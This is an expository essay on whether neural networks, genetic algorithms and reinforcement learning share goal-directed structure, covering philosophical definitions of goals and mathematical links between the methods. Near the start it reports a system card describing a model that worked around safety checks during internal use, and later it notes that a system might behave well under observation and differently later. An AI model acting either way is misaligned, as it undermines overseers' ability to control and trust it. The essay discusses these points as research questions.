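# Whether neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning share goal-directed structure

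## Three ways of training a system

Gradient descent, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning improve a computer program without anyone writing out its behaviour by hand. In each, a person chooses a numerical score, and an automatic procedure changes the program step by step to improve the score. The program is often a neural network, which consists of many simple connected units. Adjustable numbers called weights set how strongly each unit affects the next, and so determine what the network does.

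People describe all of this in terms of purpose. An engineer may say that a network is trying to predict the next word, or that a robot wants its reward, but seldom asks whether the purpose belongs to the finished program, to the procedure that trained it, or only to the person who chose the score.

The answer matters in practice. Before release, the AI company Anthropic tests its language models, which are neural networks that produce text. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which the model worked around safety checks during internal use. The company judged that these actions were aimed at finishing the user's task "rather than pursuing any independent goal". That judgement makes sense only if a trained network could have a goal of its own and observers could tell when it was acting on one.

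### One small task

Kassahun and Sommer (2003), in *Learning and Adaptation*, built a simulated world small enough to follow by hand. A robot can be in any of four positions and face any of four ways, which makes sixteen situations. It can turn left, turn right or go forward, and it has to get from a given start to a given end in as few moves as possible. From one of their starting points, the shortest route takes five moves: right, right, forward, left, left.

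Suppose a lamp marks the end and a small neural network controls the robot. The network takes the current situation as input and outputs a probability for each of the three moves. A system's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action in each situation. Here the network's weights determine the policy, and training means finding weights that bring the robot to the lamp.

**Gradient descent.** Kassahun and Sommer compared the other two methods, but gradient descent can be used in the same world if a teacher supplies the right move for every situation. Suppose the right move in one situation is a left turn, and the untrained network gives it a probability of 0.2. A formula converts the shortfall into a number called the *loss*. One common formula takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the right move, which gives a loss of 1.61 here. At a probability of 0.5 the loss would be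 0.69, and at certainty it would be zero. The training program then calculates how the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. It does this many times for all sixteen situations.

One labelled move therefore yields a separate correction for every weight in the network. But the loss measures only agreement with the teacher, so the robot need not move during training, and the lamp appears nowhere in the calculation.

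A **genetic algorithm** needs no teacher. The program starts with a population of, say, a hundred networks with random weights, lets each one drive the robot, and gives each whole run a *fitness* score. Kassahun and Sommer set the fitness at γⁿ, where n is the number of moves from start to goal and γ is a constant below 1. With γ at 0.8, a run of five moves scores 0.33 and a run of ten scores 0.11. A network that turns in circles forever scores effectively zero.

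The program then picks networks to copy, choosing fitter ones more often. It splices together the weight lists of some pairs (crossover), randomly changes some weights (mutation), and replaces weaker networks with the offspring. Then it scores the new population and repeats the cycle. A network's weights stay fixed throughout its run, and improvement comes from changing which networks are in the population. Each network gets a single fitness score for its whole run, so the score doesn't show which move or weight was at fault, and a pointless detour on a successful run gets the same credit as the turn that made it succeed.

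**Reinforcement learning.** Again the robot has no teacher, but now it receives its score during the run. Kassahun and Sommer gave a *reward* of 1 for a move that reached the goal, −1 for a move that left the robot where it was because it had driven into the boundary, and 0 for any other move. Their method, Q-learning, keeps a table of forty-eight entries, one for each move in each situation. Each entry is an estimate of the reward still to come after that move.

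In the usual form of the method, the robot mostly makes the move with the highest estimate and sometimes makes a random one. After each move, the program shifts the relevant entry part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the best estimate for the next situation, which is reduced by a constant factor because it lies in the future. The first time the robot reaches the lamp, only the estimate for the last move rises. On a later run, the estimate for the move before it rises too, because that move now leads to a situation with a high estimate, and over further runs the credit spreads back to the start. With a factor of 0.8, the estimates for the five moves of the shortest route end up at 0.41, 0.51, 0.64, 0.8 and 1. When there are too many situations for a table, a neural network can replace it, and gradient descent usually adjusts the network's weights.

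A reward measures how well a move turned out but, unlike the teacher's label, does not show what the best move would have been. Rewards also depend on what the robot does. If it never leaves its first position, it never reaches the lamp, and the program never gets the only positive reward.

Loss, fitness and reward are all forms of *training objective*, the score a training process uses to change a system or select among candidates. In the lamp world, discounted reward and fitness rank the robot's routes in the same order if it hits no walls. This is a small example of a mathematical relationship among all three methods.

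### The names are not parallel

Neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning belong to different categories. A neural network is a kind of system. A genetic algorithm is a way of searching among candidate systems, which may be networks, sets of rules or plain lists of moves. Reinforcement learning is both the problem of acting well when reward is the only guidance and the methods people use on that problem. One network can therefore go through all three kinds of training.

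Researchers have worked across these categories for decades. In *Genetic Reinforcement Learning for Neurocontrol Problems*, Whitley, Dominic and colleagues (1993) trained a small network with 35 weights to push a cart left or right so that a pole hinged on top stayed upright. In one set of runs they used a genetic algorithm and measured fitness as the time until the pole fell or the cart hit the end of its track. In the other they used a standard reinforcement-learning method, in which a second network learned to predict failure and changes in its prediction from one moment to the next served as a reward or penalty for each push. They remark that genetic algorithms are "in a sense, inherently a reinforcement learning technique", because the only feedback these algorithms use is the candidates' relative performance.

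The two methods produced different controllers. When a tilt of 12 degrees counted as failure, the genetic algorithm found a working network in all 50 attempts, and the reinforcement-learning method in 33. Whitley and colleagues then tested the successful networks from 625 random starting positions, many of which no controller could have recovered from. The median network from the genetic algorithm kept the pole up from 315 of them, compared with 196 for reinforcement learning. This is one toy problem from 1993, so it is weak evidence about which method is better in general. It does show that networks of identical design, trained on the same task, can end up with different policies depending on how the training method uses the score.

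Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, survey a family of such hybrids. They classify methods for reinforcement-learning problems by what they search. Q-learning searches for accurate estimates of future reward and derives a policy from them, whereas an evolutionary algorithm searches among policies directly. They add that many working systems combine the two approaches.

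Evolutionary methods can now train very large neural networks. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) trained existing language models with up to eight billion weights on a puzzle that involves combining given numbers to reach a target. They used an evolution strategy, a relative of the genetic algorithm that keeps one central set of weights instead of a lasting population. At each step, the program makes copies of the model (30 were enough), adds random noise to every weight in each copy, scores the copies' answers, and moves the central weights towards the noise that scored well. One model with three billion weights solved 10 per cent of the puzzles before training, 60.5 per cent after training with the evolution strategy, and 32.5 per cent after the best of the reinforcement-learning runs used for comparison.

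Asking whether neural networks and genetic algorithms share a goal-directed structure therefore compares a product with a process. It is clearer to ask separately whether the form that the training processes share amounts to having a goal, and whether the systems they produce are goal-directed. A yes to either question would not settle the other.

### Three possible bearers of a goal

Technical writing on these methods uses the word "goal" in several senses. Moriarty and colleagues write that "all reinforcement learning methods share the same goal", which is to solve a certain class of task, and in the same passage that the agent's goal is to learn a policy. For Kassahun and Sommer, the agent's goal is to maximise its reward in the long run, while its task is to reach a "goal state". The word therefore refers to the purpose of a method, the aim of a learner and a position on a grid. This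 causes no problems for engineers, since the programs run the same way whatever anyone calls them, but anyone asking whether the programs have goals needs to distinguish these uses.

The designer has a goal in the ordinary sense. Kassahun and Sommer, for example, wanted a robot that takes the shortest path, and they could have explained why.

The training process has a training objective and a rule for improving on it. The designer makes the objective to serve the aim, but the two need not closely resemble each other. In the lamp world, the aim is to take the shortest path, but the reward subtracts one for each collision with a wall, because Kassahun and Sommer wanted to discourage moves that lead nowhere. Their fitness function serves the same aim without this penalty. Whether a procedure that reliably raises a score has that score as its goal, or merely behaves like water running downhill,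 is a separate question.

The trained system is what remains when training stops. For the lamp robot, it is a set of weights or a table of estimates, and it continues to choose moves without receiving a score. An evolved network contains no copy of the fitness function, which was part of the training program. A Q-learning table is a partial exception, since its entries are estimates of reward and so retain some information about the training objective. If the trained system pursues anything, that is its *learned goal*. This goal might match the training objective, or the designer's aim, or neither. A system could also behave well in every test without having a learned goal.

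### How developers make language models in 2026

Current language models go through more than one kind of training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers start with a very large neural network and a very large body of text. At every point in the text, the network assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Gradient descent then lowers the same kind of loss as in the lamp example, with the actual next token replacing the teacher's label. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models with one billion to 379 billion weights, describes pretraining on 5.03 trillion tokens, followed by a shorter second stage on longer passages that added about 0.6 trillion.

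Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. K2-Horizon's training alternated between rewards for mathematics and rewards for coding, after an attempt with mathematics on an earlier version of the model had made its outputs lose variety. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes training a separate expert model for each field, such as mathematics or following instructions, first on good examples and then by reinforcement learning, with further models supplying the rewards. The developers then trained a single model to reproduce the experts' outputs, a step known as distillation. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) calls this sequence of examples, reinforcement learning and distillation the "standard paradigm", and credits nearly all of the model's gains to better tasks and data.

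A finished language model has therefore been trained in succession to match human text, to earn reward on set tasks and perhaps to match other models, so no single score represents "what it was trained to do". The designer's aim is separate from these objectives, and some developers write it down. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith describe the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its models. They also warn that parts of a model's character and conduct will probably not fit the description, because the company's training methods "remain imperfect and imprecise".

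### Goals and means together

The main thesis contrasts trained systems with an older kind of program, the planner. As Moriarty and colleagues describe it, a planning program has an explicit model of what each action does, and searches that model for a sequence of actions leading from an initial state to a goal state. For the lamp robot, a programmer would write down the map and the position of the lamp, and the program would work out the route. Anyone could later change the lamp's position in the program, and the robot would find a route to the new position. A trained network has no such entry to change. Nobody wrote the lamp into its weights, and whatever makes the robot head that way came out of the same long series of small changes that taught it when to turn. The thesis is that gradient descent, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning all produce a system's goals and its means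 together in this way, whereas a planner is given its goal. This claim can be read in more than one way, and at least one reading faces an early objection, because a person had already chosen the loss, the fitness function or the reward before training began.

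## What counts as having a goal

Whether a training run or a trained network has a goal depends on what a goal is, and philosophers, biologists and engineers disagree about that. Some definitions are based only on what a system does. Others require a certain kind of process inside it, or depend on where its standard of success comes from.

Six cases bring out the differences:

- A thermostat turns the heating on when a room is colder than the setting and off when it is warmer.
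- Another thermostat has jammed. It holds the room at 20 degrees although the owner has set the dial to 16.
- A ball rolls to the bottom of a bowl.
- A heart pumps blood.
- A chess program plays against a person.
- A network has reached a low error in training. Someone adds random noise to its weights, the error jumps, and gradient descent brings it down again.

### Correction by error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow sought a definition of purpose that would apply to both animals and machines. The essay grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that predicted where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it (Pickering, *The Birth of Cybernetics*).

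"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" defines teleological behaviour through a series of divisions. Behaviour is any change in an object, relative to its surroundings, that an outside observer can detect. It is active if the object itself supplies the energy, and passive if the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. Active behaviour is purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. Purposeful behaviour is *teleological* if it works by negative feedback, in which the object's remaining distance from the goal controls what it does next.

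Rosenblueth and colleagues admit that "may be interpreted" is vague, and narrow it with examples. A clock has a designer with a purpose, but its hands don't move towards any final condition, so its behaviour is orderly but not purposeful. A gun may serve a purpose, but someone can equally well fire it at random. A torpedo that seeks its target behaves purposefully, because reaching the target is part of how it works. These examples distinguish a purpose that somebody has for a machine from a purpose found in the machine's own behaviour.

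The correction also has to happen during the behaviour. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for any signal from the frog to alter the movement, so the strike is purposeful but not teleological. An engineer could likewise set a machine that cannot detect light to hit a lamp.

A thermostat connected to a heater fits the definition well, since the gap between the room's temperature and the setting controls the heating. The ball fails at the first division because gravity supplies its energy. This is a weak reason to exclude it, because the same rule makes a soaring bird passive, as Rosenblueth and colleagues accept, even though the bird is steering.

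The definition also has trouble with goals that do not exist. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, recall the philosopher Israel Scheffler's objection that people have searched for the Holy Grail, though no signal from it could have corrected their course.

### Persistence and plasticity

Later writers described the pattern that feedback tends to produce. In 1950, Gerd Sommerhoff looked for flexible behaviour that changes in relation to a target. Bedau's *Goal-directed systems and the good* sets out two features named by the philosopher Ernest Nagel. Behaviour is *plastic* with respect to some state if the system can reach that state by different paths or from different starting positions. It is *persistent* if, within limits, the system adjusts to whatever might keep it from that state.

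Nagel's standard example is the water content of human blood, which stays near 90 per cent. The kidneys take more water out of the blood when a person drinks, and the muscles release water into it when the person sweats.

Lee and McShea measure both features. Their persistence score is how much more likely a system is to move towards the goal than away from it after a disturbance, compared with chance. To measure plasticity, they start the system at different distances from the goal and compare the length of its path with that of a direct route. Checking only whether the system arrives would not be enough, because a system wandering at random on a line or a flat surface will eventually reach any given point if nothing blocks it.

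Lee and McShea tried the measures on bacteria swimming towards a chemical attractant and on a person following a source of heat. The two scores were partly independent, and they infer that goal-directedness comes in degrees and may be more than one property. The measures also apply outside physical space. A house's temperature can move towards a goal along a temperature scale, and a network's weights can similarly move through a space with one dimension for each weight.

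Having a goal in this sense does not require a mind. *Agency as Internal Control*, a more recent account based on the same two features, describes goal-directedness that "requires no intentionality".

The standard counterexample is a ball in a bowl. It reaches the bottom from any point on the side and returns there after a push, so it is plastic and persistent, yet hardly anyone thinks it has a goal. Nagel tried to exclude it by requiring that the variables governing the system be independent. Bedau answers with a pendulum on a rubber band whose length changes with air temperature. Gravity and temperature are independent, but this pendulum is no more goal-directed than an ordinary one. A steel pendulum above a magnet would satisfy even a rule that required two independent restoring forces.

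Nagel's last version requires the balance between disturbance and correction to come from how the system is put together, not from laws of nature alone. A steam engine with a governor meets this condition, because its speed no longer triggers a correction if a mechanic disconnects the governor. But a ball that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl meets it too, because the ball stops returning if someone breaks the bowl. Bedau traces these failures to trying to define goals in purely descriptive terms, without reference to value.

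Bedau also points out that this criterion would assign the wrong goal to a faulty system. Suppose a thermostat is meant to hold a room at 16 degrees but is jammed at 20. It returns the room to 20 degrees from any starting temperature and after anyone opens a window, so by this criterion its goal is 20 degrees.

This result is less of a problem for trained systems. The owner wants 16 degrees, but the device's behaviour is organised around 20. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people intend, need a definition that allows a system's goal to differ from the intended one. However, the criterion cannot explain in what sense 20 is a mistake.

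### The intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three ways a person can predict what a system will do. The person can work from the system's physics, or from its design, by assuming that each part does its job. In the third, the *intentional stance*, the person treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants.

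For Dennett, a system has beliefs and desires if assuming that it has them is a good way to predict its behavior, whatever is going on inside it. He counts even a thermostat. Nobody can predict a chess program's next move by following the electric currents in the chip, for example, and reading the code is not much easier. But someone who knows the rules and assumes that the program wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen.

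Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, adopts this as the minimal level of goal-directedness, at which a system has a goal if describing it as having one helps people predict, understand or control its behaviour. Dung holds that such goals are not a matter of opinion, because the patterns in the behaviour are objective even though people need to describe the system this way to notice them. A pocket calculator fails the test because there is no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining, so saying that it wants correct answers adds nothing. A chess program passes. Dung thinks large language models also pass, because people can best predict them by assuming that they aim to predict text accurately.

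Whether attributing a goal to a system helps predict its behavior depends largely on what counts as helping. "The ball wants to be at the bottom" gives the right forecast, but so does "things roll downhill", and a little physics also gives the speed, so the goal adds nothing to the forecast. A goal adds a little for a thermostat, because someone who knows the target can forecast the temperature without knowing whether the heater burns gas or oil.

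People also readily take the intentional stance when they don't need it. In the 1960s, users became attached to ELIZA, a program that mostly rephrased their sentences as questions. Dennett gave no exact rule for when an intentional explanation is better than a mechanical one, though later researchers have proposed formal measures.

### A represented outcome

On other views, a system has a goal only if something inside it stands for the outcome and guides its choices. In the most demanding version, the model case is a person who has an end in mind and acts to bring it about. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, describes how Nagel rejected this version. It easily explains how someone can seek the Holy Grail, since a person can think of a thing that does not exist. It also explains how a future state can seem to direct present behaviour, since the cause is the present thought of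 that state. Nagel objected that it leaves out organisms without thoughts, and processes such as a tadpole's growth into a frog.

The biologist Ernst Mayr proposed an intermediate view, in which an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, encodes the goal of the process. Nagel replied that observers cannot see the program but still reliably judge which processes have goals, so they must be judging by behaviour. Okasha finds this unconvincing, because how people recognise a goal-directed process is a different question from what makes it one. Likewise, although outsiders usually see only a neural network's outputs, its goals, if it has any, need not consist in patterns of output.

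Dung gives an exact condition of this kind for what he calls high-level goal-directedness. The system must represent how valuable different outcomes are and, separately, which actions lead to which outcomes. It combines the two to calculate an expected value for each action:

expected value of an action = sum, over the possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome given the action × value of the outcome)

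It then takes the action with the highest result. Dung contrasts this with *habitual* control, in which a system learns values for the actions themselves without representing the states they lead to.

The lamp robot's Q-learning table is a set of habits. Suppose a planner controls a second robot, using a map and a separate entry that sets the value of reaching the lamp at 1. Both robots drive to the lamp. If the lamp becomes dangerous and someone changes that entry to −1, the second robot avoids the lamp on the next run. The Q-learning table has no such entry, so the first robot keeps driving to the lamp until enough bad experiences have lowered the estimates along the route.

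The two robots behave identically until the change, so someone watching them before it has no grounds for attributing a goal to only one of them. Dung's stricter condition already distinguishes them at that point. Chess programs can differ in the same way. A program that looks ahead and scores the positions it could reach represents outcomes and their value, while one that only stored a good move for every position would not, even if it played exactly the same games. A thermostat's setting stands for a temperature, but the device does not compare what would happen with the heating on and off.

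### A standard of its own

*Defining Agency*, by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, requires more than any of these and sets three conditions for agency. Its subtitle also names "spatio-temporality", but the paper treats space and time as dimensions along which agents differ, not as a fourth condition.

*Individuality* means that the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A living cell does this by making its own membrane, but a gas in a container does not, because the container sets the boundary.

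*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system, at least sometimes, actively changes how it interacts with its environment. A kitten being warmed by its mother fails this condition because the mother controls the process. Barandiaran and colleagues do not require the system to supply the energy. The wind carries a gliding bird, for example, but the bird's own small movements determine where it goes. This condition handles the gliding bird better than the 1943 energy rule does.

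*Normativity* means that the interaction can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A bacterium, for example, can fail to find food, and that failure affects whether it survives. A planet's motion does not meet this condition, because a planet cannot fail to follow the laws of nature. Parkinson's tremors start in the person's own body, but they are not actions because no such standard applies to them.

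Barandiaran and colleagues then describe an organisation that would satisfy all three conditions. An agent is a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, and any of them would tend to run down if isolated. The network needs certain conditions in its environment, and it adjusts how it interacts with that environment in ways that help keep some of its processes going. Their clearest example is a bacterium swimming towards food. They do not restrict agency to living things, and allow that patterns of brain activity or social habits might form such networks.

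This account does not rule out an artificial agent in principle. But a thermostat's parts can sit unused for years without deteriorating, and whoever sets the dial chooses its standard. An engineer's loss function is also an imposed standard. One could object that the account defines life, or something close to it, and that a system could pursue an outcome very effectively without its own existence being at stake. That objection seems right if the aim is to predict what a machine will do. But deciding whether the goal belongs to the machine requires identifying where its standard comes from, which behaviour alone does not reveal.

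Barandiaran and Rama's later account, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, focuses on single actions. To be goal-directed, an action must begin in relation to a goal, compensate for disturbances or switch strategy on the way, and end in a way that makes sense, meaning that the system registers success and moves on, keeps trying, or gives up coherently. A training run that halts after a fixed number of steps, regardless of the error, would not meet the last requirement.

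### The six cases compared

The writers decided some of these cases themselves, such as the ball and the chess program. The other verdicts come from applying their definitions.

| Case | Feedback | Persistence and plasticity | Intentional stance | Represented outcome | Three conditions for agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes, barely | No | No |
| Thermostat jammed at 20 degrees | Yes, for 20 | Yes, for 20 | Yes, barely, for 20 | No | No |
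| Ball in a bowl | No | Yes, unless an extra condition excludes it | No | No | No |
| Heart | No | Yes, for a steady rhythm | No | No | No |
| Chess program | Yes, loosely | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it looks ahead and scores outcomes | No |
| Training run after disturbance | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Doubtful | No |

The heart, like a clock, repeats a cycle and does not approach a final condition. Its rhythm recovers from small disturbances, which is enough for persistence, but the goal would then be a steady rhythm, not the circulation of blood. Pumping blood is the heart's function, and on the usual account functions depend on a history of selection. The system that regulates blood pressure, which includes the heart, is a much better candidate for having a goal. Under the three conditions for agency, the candidate is also larger than the heart, namely the whole animal.

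The chess program fits the feedback definition only loosely because checkmate is not an object that gives off signals. But the program responds to each new position, and a position's score roughly measures how far away a win is.

The training run is the hardest case to classify. Engineers often picture gradient descent as a ball rolling down a landscape whose height is the error, and the criteria of persistence and plasticity classify the two the same way. The feedback definition distinguishes them because, in training, a computer supplies the energy and a measured error controls each change to the weights. Under the intentional stance, "it is trying to lower the error" predicts where the run will end up, but the update rule predicts both the endpoint and every step on the way. On the criterion of represented outcomes, the training program calculates how the error would respond to a small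 change in each weight, which resembles knowing what an action leads to, but it does not compare alternative outcomes and choose among them.

### When process and product come apart

A training process can satisfy the feedback definition while the system it produces does not. Suppose a network for the lamp robot receives only the number of the current move, from one to five, and gradient descent trains it to output the moves of the shortest route in order. The error controls every change to the weights during training, but the finished network gets no information about where the robot is. It works without feedback, like the 1943 machine that could hit a lamp without detecting light. If someone starts the robot one position to the side, it makes the same five moves and misses the lamp.

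A search that uses no feedback can still produce a network that does. Suppose an engineer tries to balance the pole on a cart from the experiments by Whitley and colleagues by generating ten thousand sets of random weights, testing them all, and keeping the best. This search corrects no errors, because no test result changes any of the weights. But if one of the sets works, the resulting network uses feedback in the plainest sense, reading the tilt of the pole and pushing against it many times a second.

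Even when process and product both qualify, they can have different goals. In the version of the lamp task with a teacher, training returns to agreement with the teacher's labels, while the trained robot returns to the lamp. If someone adds noise to the weights during training, further training repairs the damage. After training, nothing repairs the weights, but if someone moves the robot, it still finds its way to the lamp. Anyone who calls "the system" goal-directed therefore has to specify what returns to which state, and after which disturbance.

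### What alignment researchers add

AI alignment researchers studied what counts as having a goal because many arguments about dangerous AI assume that advanced systems will pursue goals. They often described a goal as a *utility function*, a rule that assigns a number to each possible outcome or course of events, and an agent as something that makes the number as high as it can.

Rohin Shah showed in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that this description fits any behaviour. A robot that only twitches, for example, perfectly maximises a function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of twitches it produces and 0 to every other course of events. This is a more general form of the problem with the ball. One common repair is to count a system as goal-directed only if the utility function explains its behaviour more simply than the mechanism does, which brings the definition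 close to Dennett's.

Shah suggests that a system is goal-directed if we can predict its behaviour in *new* circumstances by working out what would best achieve a particular goal. Plasticity already covers different starting points, but Shah's version emphasises situations unlike those the system has encountered before. This matters for trained networks, which may do well on familiar inputs just by repeating learned responses.

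Richard Ngo's essay "Goals and Agency" lists six traits that a system can have to different degrees. The system understands that it is part of the world. It considers many possible plans, and judges them by their outcomes. It gives weight to effects that are distant or far in the future. It works as a unit towards the plan it judges best, and it adapts the plan when circumstances change. Most of these traits develop the idea of a represented outcome, but the concern with distant effects is new. A thermostat that reacts only to the present temperature has a goal by several of the older definitions, but people don't consider it a threat. Ngo also suggests describing a system's goals in the system's own concepts, which may differ from an observer's.

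Writers in this field also generally distinguish having a goal from being able to achieve it. A poor chess player may want to win as much as a champion does. A system needs some minimum ability for its behaviour to reveal a goal. Beyond that minimum, most proposals link stronger goal-directedness to more efficient pursuit rather than more frequent success.

Researchers disagree about how to choose a definition of "goal". Some look for one that fits most of the intuitions that recur in the literature. Others would start with the arguments about AI risk and ask what sense of "goal" those arguments need, accepting that there may be none that makes them work. Ngo has argued for definitions that help predict a system's behaviour from how developers trained it, before anyone has watched it act. A system might behave well under observation and differently later, so its past behaviour could be a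 poor guide.

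## What the three training processes have in common

A training run that recovers after a disturbance was the hardest of the six cases to classify, and its classification might also depend on the training method. But if gradient descent, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning all change a system by the same rule, the same classification should apply to all three. Several mathematical results support the idea of a common rule, and one small calculation is enough to show what they establish.

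Suppose a network's performance depends on a single weight, θ (theta), and equals 10 − (θ − 3)². Performance is 6 when θ is 1 and reaches its maximum of 10 when θ is 3. Training starts with θ near 1.

### From the Price equation to a general law

In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, the evolutionary biologist Steven Frank (2025) derives one formula for natural selection and most learning algorithms. He starts from the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to describe evolution. The equation applies to any population whose members each have a measurable property.

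Here the population consists of three versions of the network, in equal numbers, with θ at 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. The equation uses these symbols:

- qᵢ is the share of the population that version i makes up before an update, and qᵢ′ is its share afterwards.
- θᵢ is the weight of version i before the update, and θᵢ′ is the weight of its copies afterwards.
- θ̄ is the average weight, which is the sum of qᵢθᵢ over all versions.
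- Δ stands for the change in whatever follows it.

The change in the average is the sum of qᵢ′θᵢ′ minus the sum of qᵢθᵢ. Adding and subtracting the sum of qᵢ′θᵢ splits this change into two parts:

Δθ̄ = Σ Δqᵢ θᵢ + Σ qᵢ′ Δθᵢ

The first part of the change comes from some versions becoming more common while their weights stay fixed, and the second comes from changes in the weights themselves. Frank (2017) illustrates this split in *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* with a transport planner who rates each way of travelling. The average rating can change because more people take the train, or because the rating of trains changes.

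To get from here to the general law, Frank defines the relative fitness of a version, wᵢ, as qᵢ′ divided by qᵢ. A version whose share doubles has a relative fitness of 2, and the average is always 1. The first part of the equation then equals the covariance of w and θ, a measure of how far the two rise and fall together. A covariance is also the variance of θ multiplied by the slope of the straight line that best fits w against θ. Selection therefore moves the average by

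variance of θ × slope of relative fitness on θ.

With many weights, the variance becomes a table of variances and covariances, **M**, and the slope becomes a list of slopes, **f**. Frank calls the second part of the Price equation the bias, **b**, adds a random term **ξ** (xi) that averages zero, and arrives at

Δθ̄ = **M f** + **b** + **ξ**

The force **f** usually measures how steeply performance rises with each weight. The metric **M** sets how far the weights move in response. The bias covers other systematic changes, such as momentum, which carries part of each step into the next.

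Gradient descent has no population, but it can be treated as the limiting case of a population whose versions become more and more alike. As they do, the slope of the best-fit line approaches the gradient, which is the slope of performance at a single point. The variance shrinks towards zero, so another quantity has to serve as **M**. In plain gradient descent, **M** is the learning rate, a constant the engineer chooses. In Newton's method, **M** is the inverse of the curvature, so the step is longer where the slope changes slowly.

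### One update, four ways

Suppose each of the three versions leaves copies in proportion to its performance. They perform at 5.59, 6.00 and 6.39, with an average of 5.99. Their shares change from a third each to 0.311, 0.334 and 0.355, and the average weight rises from 1 to 1.00445. The formula gives the same result directly. The variance of θ is 0.00667, performance rises by 4 per unit of θ, and dividing by 5.99 turns performance into relative fitness:

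0.00667 × 4 ÷ 5.99 = 0.00445

A gradient method starts with one network at θ = 1, where the slope is also 4. It moves uphill because a higher score means better performance; if the score were a loss, it would move downhill. With a learning rate of 0.001112, the step is 0.00445.

For reinforcement learning, suppose the program keeps a central value of 1, tries 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 at random, and receives the performance as its reward. A *policy-gradient* method adjusts the policy directly from the rewards, without a table of estimates. It moves the centre by a constant times the reward times the value tried minus the centre. This rule is standard when trials follow a bell curve, and the three equally likely values give the same average here. With the constant at 1/5.99, trying 1.1 moves the centre up by 0.10662, trying 0.9 moves it down by 0.09327, and trying 1.0 leaves it in place. The three moves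 again average 0.00445.

A single trial can move the centre more than twenty times as far as the average movement, and one trial in three moves it the wrong way. Practical methods reduce this noise by subtracting the average reward from each trial's reward before moving the centre. Trying 1.1 then moves the centre up by 0.0066. Trying 0.9 also moves it up, by 0.0067, because a below-average reward now pushes the centre away from the value that produced it.

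| Method | Metric | Force | First move from θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection among three versions | Variance, 0.00667 | Slope of relative fitness, 0.667 | 0.00445 |
| Gradient step | Learning rate, 0.001112 | Slope of performance, 4 | 0.00445 |
| Policy gradient | Learning rate, 0.001112 | Slope estimated from rewards, 4 on average | 0.00445 on average |
| Newton's method | Inverse of curvature, 0.5 | Slope of performance, 4 | 2 |

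Newton's method reaches the maximum in one step because this performance curve has the same curvature everywhere. The other three moves match only because of the settings used. With a larger learning rate or a wider spread of versions, the steps would differ in length but still point the same way.

### Random mutation and the gradient

Whether the match extends to realistic networks is a harder question. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, answered it for a very simple form of evolution, which works on one network at a time:

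1. Calculate the network's loss.
2. Mutate the network by adding a small random number to every weight. The numbers follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a variance of σ².
3. If the loss has not risen, keep the mutated network. If it has risen by ΔU, keep the mutated network with probability e^(−βΔU), and otherwise restore the old weights. The constant β sets how strict the test is.
4. Repeat.

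The weights drift down the gradient even though the procedure never calculates it. Mutations are as likely to raise the loss as to lower it, but the procedure rejects some of those that raise it, and it rejects more of them where the slope is steep.

The network at θ = 1 shows the effect if its loss is its performance with the sign reversed. Let β be 1, and let each mutation be +0.01 or −0.01 with equal probability. The upward mutation lowers the loss, so the procedure always keeps it. The downward mutation raises the loss by 0.0401, so the procedure keeps it 96.1 per cent of the time. The average move is therefore 0.000197, close to the 0.0002 that gradient descent would produce with a learning rate of βσ²/2. With mutations ten times larger, the match is poorer, because the average move is 0.0168 and gradient descent would produce 0.02.

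Whitelam and colleagues proved that as the mutations shrink, the weights x follow

dx/dt = −(βσ²/2) ∇U(x) + random noise,

where U is the loss and ∇U its gradient. If the procedure accepts only mutations that do not raise the loss, the drift still follows the gradient, but its speed no longer depends on the steepness.

The proof does not depend on the network's design, but it requires the loss to be a fixed function of the weights and the mutations to be small enough that the loss changes almost linearly across each one. It also excludes populations, crossover and changes to the network's wiring. Whitelam and colleagues note that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent. In their simulations, the correspondence still appeared with mutations of ordinary size, in both shallow and deep networks.

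In the small example, each surviving mutation moves the weight by 0.01, fifty times the average drift. Because of this noise, a single run mostly wanders, and only the average over many runs resembles a smooth descent.

### Reinforcement and replication

Reinforcement learning has its own exact link with evolution. *Learning through reinforcement and replicator dynamics* (Börgers and Sarin, 1997) studied a simple learning rule from psychology in games. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the rule in modern notation. A learner picks action a with probability p and receives a payoff u between 0 and 1. It then raises p by αu(1 − p), where α is the step size, and lowers the probability of every other action by a fraction αu of its current value.

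Suppose a learner picks left or right with equal probability, left pays 0.8, right pays 0.4, and α is 0.1. Picking left raises the probability of left by 0.04, and picking right lowers it by 0.02. The average change is a rise of 0.01. In general, the average change in the probability of an action is

α × p × (payoff of the action − average payoff).

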